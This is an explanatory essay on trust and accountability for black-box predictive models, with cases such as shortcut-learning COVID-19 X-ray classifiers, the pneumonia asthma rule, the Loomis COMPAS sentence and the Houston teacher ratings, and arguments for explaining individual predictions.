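# Trust and Accountability in Black-Box Predictive Models, and the Case for Explaining Individual Predictions

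## What is a black-box predictive model, and what is an explanation of one prediction?

A predictive model is a function, usually learned from past cases, that turns facts about a new case into a score or a label. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and judges in some countries consult them when deciding whether to grant bail. A model is a black box if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output because its owner keeps it secret, it is too complex, or both. Deep neural networks, the models behind most recent progress in artificial intelligence, are the standard example.

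Over the past decade, a large research field called explainable AI has grown out of the worry that people can't sensibly trust such models or hold anyone to account for decisions based on them. Much of the field proposes explaining each prediction individually. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, added legal pressure when it took effect in May 2018, though lawyers dispute how much. Some researchers instead think thorough testing is enough, and others want models that people can read in the first place.

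### How a lender's model comes to refuse a loan

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will default. Its records pair a list of features for each past borrower, such as income, age and missed payments, with whether that borrower defaulted. Engineers choose a type of model with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and set them to arbitrary starting values. A training procedure then computes a risk score for each past borrower, measures how far the scores are from the real outcomes, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these steps many thousands of times.

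The engineers keep some of the records out of training and test the model on them. One common measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

Now a new applicant asks for a loan. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) uses a running example in which the model returns a risk value of 0.794, which a bank employee has to recognise as high. The bank refuses the loan. The model supplied only the number. People at the bank decided how much risk was too much, so that part of the refusal was never hidden inside the model.

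Lenders have good reason to want the most accurate model they can get. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) explains that better risk estimates affect how much capital a bank must hold, how much it sets aside for losses and how it prices its loans. Even small gains matter, and *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) reports that a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, improved the test AUC for credit default by 1.25%. That is three times the gain from a typical model launch with a significant business outcome, and the lender put the models into production for more than 100 million users. Some of these networks are very large. *CADENCE* (2026) describes a family of models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 24 billion banking events and then adapted to credit scoring and other tasks.

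### Why nobody can read a deep network like a rule

An old-fashioned scorecard might add 40 points for five years with the same employer, subtract 60 for a missed payment, and reject anyone who scores below 500. A rejected applicant could redo the sum by hand and find out exactly why she was rejected.

A deep network also does arithmetic, but in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function (for instance, one that turns negative numbers into zero) and passes the result to the next layer. A small network with 60 features, two inner layers of 1,000 units each and one output has 60 × 1,000 + 1,000 × 1,000 + 1,000 = 1,061,000 weights. The bank could print all of them, but they would explain almost nothing. Because of the nonlinear steps, the effect of an extra €1,000 of income depends on the applicant's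 other 59 features, so no single weight measures how much income counts.

Zednik points out that developers usually have access to these values, yet are often the first to ask for an explanation. They chose the architecture, the learning procedure and the data, but not the weights. What the network has learned from the data may also be spread across many weights. Zednik therefore follows the philosopher Paul Humphreys in treating opacity as relative to a person. On this view, a system is opaque to somebody who lacks the knowledge needed to explain what it does, and different people need different knowledge.

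The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in the 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"*, separated three sources of opacity:

- **Deliberate secrecy.** The bank could show how its model works but prefers not to, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming the score.
- **Lack of technical skill.** The bank publishes everything, but most people cannot read code or statistics.
- **Scale and complexity.** Even a skilled engineer with full access cannot follow how so many weights combine to produce the output.

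The remedy depends on which of these makes a model opaque. A court order or a disclosure rule can end secrecy, and an applicant refused on the basis of a secret scorecard needs only to see the scorecard. An expert adviser can make up for a lack of skill. Neither disclosure nor expert advice helps much when a model has a million interacting weights, so the case for special explanation techniques is strongest there.

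Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Under "shallow" opacity, the affected person does not know how the system reached its output, but the institution could find out. Under "standard" opacity, the experts do not know either. Under "deep" opacity, the experts could not possibly find out. If much of the opacity in lending turned out to be deep, explanation techniques could not remove it.

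### Explaining a model and explaining a prediction

One alternative to a black box is an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Examples include the scorecard and a short decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. But even a simple type of model can grow too large to follow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) observe in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a model that adds up weighted features is easy to follow with ten features but practically impossible to follow with thousands.

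The other answer is to keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after training. Such an explanation can be global, describing the model's behaviour as a whole, or local, accounting for one prediction. The two can differ. For example, income may matter most across all loan applicants, but the model may score one applicant with a high income as risky because she missed two payments. The bank could publish an accurate global explanation of its model without telling her why she was refused.

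Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the best-known early argument for local explanations. They define explaining a prediction as presenting text or images that show how the parts of a case relate to the model's output. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, each with a weight. A doctor can compare this list with her own knowledge of flu and accept or reject the prediction. This form of explanation, which gives a number for each feature's contribution, is called feature attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced a method called LIME to produce it.

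*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) lists three questions that local methods address: which feature mattered most to this prediction, which training record mattered most, and what smallest change to the input would have changed the output. An answer to the third is a counterfactual explanation, such as "with €4,000 more income, the bank would have approved the loan".

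A post-hoc explanation, whatever its form, is separate from the model and can be wrong about it. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for a match only on inputs close to the one being explained, and concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. A short explanation of a complex model therefore nearly always leaves something out, and much of the later dispute is about whether the omissions matter.

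An explanation can also identify what caused a decision without justifying it. Müller argues that a person who asks "why?" after a rejected credit card application wants reasons that would justify the decision, not only an account of what caused it. For example, "Your postcode raised your risk score" may be faithful to the model but still be a bad reason to refuse someone.

### Trust, trustworthiness and accountability

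Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* opens its analysis with this distinction, which is standard in philosophy. The entry is mainly about trust between people, and it separates trust from mere reliance. Someone can rely on an alarm clock, but if it breaks she is disappointed, not betrayed. On that view, "reliance" may be the better word for what people do with a model, though researchers mostly use "trust".

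*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust precisely enough to test. It calls a stated thing that the model should do, such as predicting correctly or not discriminating by race, a "contract". The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it is capable of fulfilling it. A person trusts the model if she believes it has this capability and accepts the risk of being wrong. Her trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, which can be tested by making the model worse and seeing whether her trust drops. If a loan officer trusts a model because its screen is well designed, she will trust the worsened model just as much, so her trust in the original was unwarranted even if that model was excellent.

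The practical goal of an explanation is appropriate reliance, which means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An explanation should therefore not simply make people trust a model more, and one that leads a loan officer to distrust a bad model has succeeded.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways a model can earn warranted trust, and compare them to two ways of judging a doctor. People can see that the model's reasoning is sound, much as a patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies for her advice. Or they can see that it performs well in tests resembling its real use, as with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. If good test performance were always enough, the case for explanations would be much weaker. But seeing the model's reasoning isn't always enough either, because it doesn't help someone who has no idea what good reasoning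 about the task looks like.

Accountability, by contrast, concerns people and institutions. The usual definition, from Bovens's 2007 article on European governance, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, because it distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. Openness alone is not enough either, since publishing a document does not mean that anyone in particular will scrutinise it.

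Bovens was writing about public authorities, but researchers now apply the definition to algorithms, as *Accountability Capture* (2025) does. In the loan case the bank is the actor, because the model has no obligations and nothing to lose and so cannot be one. An explanation of the refusal would help the bank with only one part of the relationship, the duty to explain and justify. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports that the definition's proponents consider explainability necessary but not sufficient for accountability in this setting.

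### Who asks for reasons

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) that nobody should call a system interpretable without saying to whom. They distinguish six roles, one of which belongs to the people whose data trained the model. Four parties matter most for individual predictions.

The engineer wants to improve the model. She asks why it fails on certain cases and whether it has learned a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts well in the training and test data but is not a sound basis for the decision.

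The person using the prediction, here the loan officer, wants to make a good decision on this application and needs to know whether to follow the score.

The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her, so that she can challenge the decision or get a different one next time. Her questions are about her income and payment history, and the network's internal variables are of little use to her.

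The regulator looks for patterns that break the law. In Zednik's example, a model has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk.

The applicant's and the lender's interests can conflict. The applicant would like to know how to lower her score, but Tomsett and colleagues note that the lender may fear her knowing this, because an applicant who understands the model well can game it.

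Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations and found that local explanations went overwhelmingly to engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before release. Loan officers received them in at least one case, but the affected public rarely did. This finding fits poorly with the case for local explanations, which is often made on the applicant's behalf. However, the sample was small and the interviews date from 2019 or before, so practice may have changed.

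### The argument in premises

Few people think every prediction needs an explanation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) exempts systems whose mistakes have no significant consequences, and systems for problems so well studied and validated in real use that people trust the systems despite some errors. Its examples are postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. The argument for explaining individual predictions covers the remaining cases. Its engineering half comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, and its premise about justification from the literature on accountability.

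1. Many of the most accurate predictive models are black boxes, and institutions use them for decisions with serious consequences for people.
2. Good results on test data do not show that such a model deserves trust, still less that a particular prediction does. Those who think testing is enough deny this.
3. Whoever acts on a prediction owes a justification to someone who can question it and impose consequences, and cannot give one without knowing what the prediction rested on.
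4. A post-hoc procedure can find out what the prediction rested on and state it briefly without misrepresenting the model. Critics of these methods doubt this most.
5. People who receive such explanations can put them to use: engineers find shortcuts, loan officers rely on the model more appropriately, and applicants can contest a refusal or change their circumstances.
6. An interpretable model could not do the same job about as accurately. Those who want readable models deny this, and if they are right there is no black box left to explain.

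Therefore, each consequential prediction of a black-box model should come with its own explanation.

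## Why is high accuracy on test data not enough to trust a model?

Suppose the lender's model gets 95% of its test cases right. If new applicants resemble the test cases, the lender can expect about 500 errors in its next 10,000 decisions. The 95% figure doesn't show which decisions are wrong, so a loan officer reviewing one application can't tell from it whether the model has made an error.

The errors may also fall mostly on one group. Suppose 9,400 of the applicants are salaried and 600 are self-employed. A model that predicts correctly for 98% of the salaried applicants but only 48% of the self-employed, which is no better than a coin toss, is right 9,500 times out of 10,000, or again 95%.

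### Confidence scores as another way to find the errors

Most classifiers can report a probability with each answer, which gives people another way to look for doubtful predictions besides explanations. If the probabilities are calibrated, they match how often the predicted outcome occurs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a filter for unsafe posts, where roughly 80% of the posts scored at 0.8 are unsafe.

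Confidence scores can show which predictions are more likely to be wrong, even when no prediction is explained. Suppose the lender's model is 99% confident about 9,000 applications and only 59% confident about the other 1,000. If it is calibrated, it makes about 90 errors in the first group and 410 in the second. The lender can have its staff decide the 1,000 doubtful cases and use the model only for the rest, where it is about 99% accurate. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) reports an experiment in which confidence scores affected how far people trusted individual predictions, but local explanations did not.

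Good calibration alone does not make a model's confidence scores useful for identifying its errors. A model that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but it gives its wrong predictions the same score as its correct ones.

A neural network's probabilities often need correcting before use. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that networks had become worse calibrated even as their error rates fell, and recommended a simple remedy called temperature scaling. For a yes-no question, a network converts a raw score z into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)), where T is normally 1. Engineers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit a held-out set of cases. With T = 2, a raw score of 4 gives a probability of 88% instead of 98%. As *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, accuracy stays the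 same, because the model still gives the same answers.

However, engineers can fit T only to cases they already have. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, noted that real inputs often differ from the training data, and that people especially need good estimates of uncertainty when they do. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calibration then worsens faster than accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026) improved language models' calibration on questions unlike their training data, though some miscalibration remained. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ran over 1,600 experiments on medical image classifiers and proposed a training method that gave the lowest calibration error in 10 of 12 settings that matched the training data, but was only competitive with other methods when the data differed.

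Shortcuts are a more serious problem for confidence scores, because they can make a model confidently wrong. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied models that answer only when their confidence passes a threshold. Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five of their datasets, which included photographs, text and chest X-rays. But it often did little for accuracy on the group where the model was weakest, and sometimes lowered it. In one dataset, the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and hair colour was correlated with gender. Within the weakest group in that dataset, the model was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident.

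Jones and colleagues' method could fix this by training models to do about equally well on every group, but engineers must know which groups matter before they train the model.

### How a shortcut passes the test

Held-out test cases are usually a random part of the same data as the training cases, so any shortcut in the training cases is also in the test set, and a model that exploits it scores well.

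*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how a shortcut lets a model fit most training cases correctly and confidently. Those cases then produce almost no error, so training does little to adjust the weights towards the features that matter. The model then fits the few exceptions one by one, in a way that doesn't carry over to new cases. It may do well on data like the training data but fail badly when the data changes even slightly.

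*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes shortcuts from spurious correlations, which can exist in the data without the model using them. Searching the data for suspicious patterns is therefore not enough, and someone also has to find out what the model uses.

### The asthma rule

A well-known example dates from the mid-1990s, when researchers in a large project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features.

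The researchers had also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* recounts that when the researchers asked them about the rule, the doctors said it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that these patients died less often than others.

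A hospital that followed such a model might have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had been keeping them alive. More test data of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake, because asthmatics tend to survive in the records of any hospital that gives them this care. The records describe what happened to patients under treatment, but the project required predictions of what would happen without it.

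The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by removing that feature and retraining. They rejected the neural networks anyway, because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive care, the networks might have treated pregnancy as a sign of low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, because they could change the weight it gave to asthma.

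Caruana and colleagues later trained a new readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 1,542 of whom had died. The model again gave asthmatics a lower risk. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that early or aggressive care explains those patterns too.

The story is good evidence that test accuracy can mislead, but nobody in it explained a neural network's prediction. The researchers saw the pattern in a readable model and inferred that the networks must have learned it too. The story is therefore better evidence for readable models than for explanations added afterwards.

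### Message headers and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It got 94.0% of the test posts right, but their explanation method, LIME, showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject and come largely from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

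To see how the classifier would do on other data, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject. They also trained a second classifier on posts with many of the misleading features removed.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would give 50% on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned very little about religion, but an engineer who went by the test scores would still have chosen it. Ribeiro and colleagues then recruited people online who were not machine learning experts, showed them explanations from both classifiers for a few posts, and asked which would do better in the real world. They were good at picking the right one. In another experiment, recruits looked at explanations and marked words for deletion.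 After three rounds, each taking under four minutes, the resulting classifier did much better on the web pages, which the recruits had never seen.

Testing the model on the web pages also exposed the flaw, so a tester could have found it without LIME. But the tester would have needed a reason to doubt the 94% accuracy, and would then have had to find and label hundreds of new pages.

For their other demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The model learned to predict "wolf" whenever it detected snow or a light background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the model had classified a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky.

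Ten of the 27 students trusted the model to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations that highlighted the parts of each image that led to the prediction. After seeing the explanations, three students trusted the model and 25 mentioned the snow.

These are large changes, but the experiment was small and had no comparison group. Some students may have changed their answers because the researchers asked the same questions twice. Most students (17 of 27) also did not trust the model even before they saw an explanation. The experiment didn't include a good model, so it cannot show whether students would still trust one after seeing explanations of its predictions.

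### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

The husky model was artificial, but the same thing happened by accident and on a much larger scale in 2020, when researchers reported many neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt models of this kind to find out what they had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020).

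The positive and negative cases in the usual training data came from different places. In DeGrave and colleagues' version, 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from journal figures and websites, while the negative cases came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. A model could do well by recognising the source of an image without detecting any disease.

The models performed well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues then computed saliency maps, a form of feature attribution that highlights the pixels that most influence a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, arrows drawn on the image, and the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

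A saliency map can be misleading, so they checked by editing the images. They swapped the side markers of one positive and one negative X-ray. The model's log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and their reported p-value implies that only four had a larger effect.

Testing at a new hospital exposed only part of the problem. Networks can identify a patient's sex from an X-ray, even at new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the old and new hospitals, a model can do well at both partly by identifying men. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease, and warn that external testing alone may not reveal a bad model.

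The models probably did little harm. DeGrave said it was safe to assume that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021).

Better data may help more than better networks. Janizek told Physics World that the choice of network architecture had a limited effect, whereas changing the data had a sizeable one. Data can also be screened for shortcuts without explaining any prediction. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that are each trained to detect one shortcut and then used to check whether it separates the positive from the negative cases in a dataset. These models found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals.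 Such screening finds only the shortcuts that someone has thought to look for.

### Shortcuts in recent models

Researchers have known about these failures for years, but the newest models still learn shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) trained image classifiers on data with strong shortcuts and selected the versions with the best accuracy on held-out data, as engineers normally do. The selected models relied heavily on the shortcuts and did consistently badly on cases without them. When the shortcut was simple, such as a watermark on photographs of smiling faces, the models used almost nothing else.

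Large pre-trained models, which hospitals can adapt to many tasks, also carry information that could serve as a shortcut. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports that the internal features of UNI, a model for images of tissue samples, predicted which hospital an image came from with an AUC of 0.948. A correction reduced this to 0.579, close to chance, while the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. However, hospitals also differ in how ill their patients are, so removing all information about the hospital can also remove useful medical information.

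Researchers now also look for shortcuts inside the network. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that shortcut behaviour in medical AI is well documented but its mechanism is poorly understood, and tries to locate the components responsible in a chest X-ray model.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a language model to help find the spurious cues that an image model relies on. It tests this on pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a drain. A model that has learned to detect drains will find patients whom doctors have already diagnosed, and may miss the others. The researchers broke down an image model's internal signals into 12,288 components and kept the 120 that best separated X-rays with pneumothorax from those without. They then asked a language model to judge how likely each component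 was to represent a spurious cue, without giving it labels for which images contained drains. They used its judgements to adjust how much a classifier relied on the suspicious components. This approach still depends on finding out what a model uses, but it works on the model as a whole and doesn't explain individual predictions.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

If the problem is inadequate testing, better testing may solve it. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. London argues that they were right to use both because careful studies can establish that a treatment works even if nobody can explain why.

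London adds that plausible explanations have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. Experienced doctors also make many judgements that they cannot fully explain. If a black box is more accurate than the alternatives, refusing to use it means more missed diagnoses. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", unless that preference brings patients some benefit that makes up for the errors.

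In London's alternative reading of the asthma case, the model was correct that asthmatics who receive standard care die less often. The error was using it to decide who can safely go without hospital care, which the data could not show. London's remedy is to validate each model for a specific use, much as regulators approve a drug for specific conditions, and to forbid other uses.

London wants developers to go beyond ordinary test scores by validating a model on several datasets, comparing it with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and continuing to audit it afterwards. The newsgroup classifier and the COVID-19 models would have failed the first step. It remains disputed whether a model that passes all three steps still needs explaining.

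The best evidence for London's side now comes from a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

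The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, and the AI group met that standard because the upper limit was 18% higher. Because the confidence interval includes 1, the trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

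Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly received a negative result. AI also reduced the reading workload by 44% in the interim results, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

A test on stored images measures how well a model reproduces old labels, whereas the trial by Gommers and colleagues followed women for years and counted the cancers that screening had missed. If the system had relied on a shortcut that made it overlook many tumours, more of them should have appeared later as interval cancers. The researchers could check this without knowing how the system worked.

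*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers the charge of lethal prejudice by arguing that doctors may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that designers should account for this. An accurate system does not help if doctors ignore it. But this argument depends on how doctors behave, and the Swedish radiologists used their system to good effect. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The Swedish trial fits this distinction because the system did not act on its own, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

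### How far validation reaches

The usual reply to London is that a trial validates a system only for the people and conditions in the trial. The Swedish study tested a single product, version 1.7.0 of a system called Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). Sweden invites most eligible women for screening every one and a half to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The results don't establish how well the system would work with different equipment, with longer gaps between screenings, or without a radiologist.

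This objection is weak by itself because it also applies to drugs. Doctors constantly prescribe drugs to patients who differ from those in the trials, and London's rule against untested uses already allows for the difference. The objection is stronger for models because a drug is the same substance in every hospital, whereas a new scanner changes a model's inputs and a software update changes the model. The COVID-19 models lost half their performance when the hospital changed. Trials are also slow. The first women joined the Swedish trial in April 2021, and the full results appeared in January 2026. If a hospital required this level of evidence for every version, its software would always be out of date.

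Some tests are also impossible to run. To check directly whether asthmatics with pneumonia are safe without hospital care, doctors would have to send them home and count the deaths. Caruana and colleagues note that altering patients' care to collect unbiased data is usually unethical. Lenders have a milder form of this problem. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so it has no outcomes for those it refused.

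Even when a test is possible, testers have to know which groups to compare. Jones and colleagues describe a model that detects fluid around the lungs. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so the model can learn to detect the tube instead and fail on patients who don't have one. These patients matter most because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet, but a good overall score can hide the failure. Once someone suspects the tubes, it is easy to test patients with and without them separately. Explanations are useful here because they suggest what to test, and the test then shows whether the suspicion was right. DeGrave and colleagues did this when they followed up their saliency maps by swapping the side markers.

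This is a strong reason to explain enough predictions to audit a model, but not to explain every prediction to the person it affects. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed choosing a small, varied set of predictions for people to inspect. A single explanation may reveal nothing. Janizek told the Allen School that an AI system might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that "problems only become clear once you look at many images".

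## Why is it hard to hold anyone to account for an opaque model's decision?

An audit can improve a model, but it may come too late for someone who has already lost a loan or a job because of the model. She wants somebody to answer for that one decision, and the model's opacity can make that harder at several points.

Suppose the bank in the loan example rejects an applicant who believes it has made a mistake but can't say what the mistake is. The bank may have recorded a missed payment that never happened, or the model may have treated her postcode as a sign of risk. She would need different evidence for each complaint. Without knowing what her score was based on, she can only insist that she is creditworthy.

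She asks the loan officer, who tells her that her score was 0.794 and that the bank refuses anyone with a score that high. He doesn't know what raised it, so he can't justify the result. His managers chose the cut-off, but they refer questions about the score to the software company. The company replies that it only supplies scores and that the bank decides whom to refuse. It may add that its method is a trade secret. Even if all these statements are true, a court would still have to work out whose conduct caused the error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that this becomes harder as systems become more complex.

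### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible. Matthias thinks this is fair only if the manufacturer or operator can predict the machine's behaviour, and with a learning machine they cannot, even in principle. Giving up such machines is not a realistic option, so society faces a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

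Being unable to predict a model's decision doesn't necessarily remove responsibility for it. A lender can't predict which of its model's decisions will be wrong, but it knows that some will be and chose to use the model anyway. People are often held responsible for risks they knowingly took without foreseeing the particular accident. Accountability in Bovens's sense also doesn't require blame. The lender may owe the applicant an explanation and a corrected decision even if nobody there behaved badly. Opacity can make this more modest obligation hard to meet too, because the lender can't explain a decision if it can't find out how the model reached it.

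When an automated system fails, people sometimes blame the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the human operator may absorb the blame, protecting the technology's reputation. Elish's examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of an Air France Airbus. According to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, but US regulations make the pilots legally responsible throughout.

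The loan officer would be in the same position if the bank made him sign every refusal without giving him the reasons for the score or the authority to overrule it. Adding a human to the process does not by itself make anyone properly accountable. Explanations could give the officer real control, but if he has no time to check them, they could make things worse for him, because he could no longer say he had no way of knowing.

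### Loomis and the secret risk score

The best-known American case began with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge then received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely offenders are to commit further crimes. It rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales.

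The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation. Loomis received two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check whether the score was accurate. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighed the factors. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, noting that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as the entry recording 12 arrests. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not as the deciding factor, and required them to explain what else supports the sentence.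 Reports must also include warnings about the secrecy and about studies suggesting that the tool may rate too many minority offenders as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

The main obstacle here was secrecy. Justice Shirley Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests did just as well as COMPAS, so COMPAS may not have needed to be complex. The secrecy also made it hard for the court to understand the tool. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, and Abrahamson wrote that when the justices asked both sides how it worked, "few answers were available". The court was partly at fault, because it had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe on the subject.

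A faithful explanation of Loomis's score would have shown him whether his gender had raised it and what else he could dispute, but not whether COMPAS was accurate for offenders in Wisconsin, where nobody had yet completed a validation study. It might not have changed his sentence either. The judge later said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, although nobody can test that claim.

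### The Houston teachers

In 2011, Houston's school district began rating teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the improvement in a teacher's students' test scores with the statewide average. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

teacher's index = value-added score / standard error

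Suppose a teacher's students improved by 3 points less than average and the standard error was 1.5. Dividing −3 by 1.5 gives her an index of −2. The district rated any teacher with an index below −2 as "well below" average, so teachers with indexes of −1.99 and −2.01 received different ratings, although the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between them. The district's goal was to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

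The teachers' union and several teachers sued the district. The evidence in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) showed that SAS kept its method secret even from the district, which had never checked the scores or paid anyone else to do so. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores despite having much more access to the code than any teacher would get. If someone found an error in a teacher's score, the district would not promptly correct it. Correcting it would have required paying to reanalyze the whole district, which could have changed every other teacher's score.

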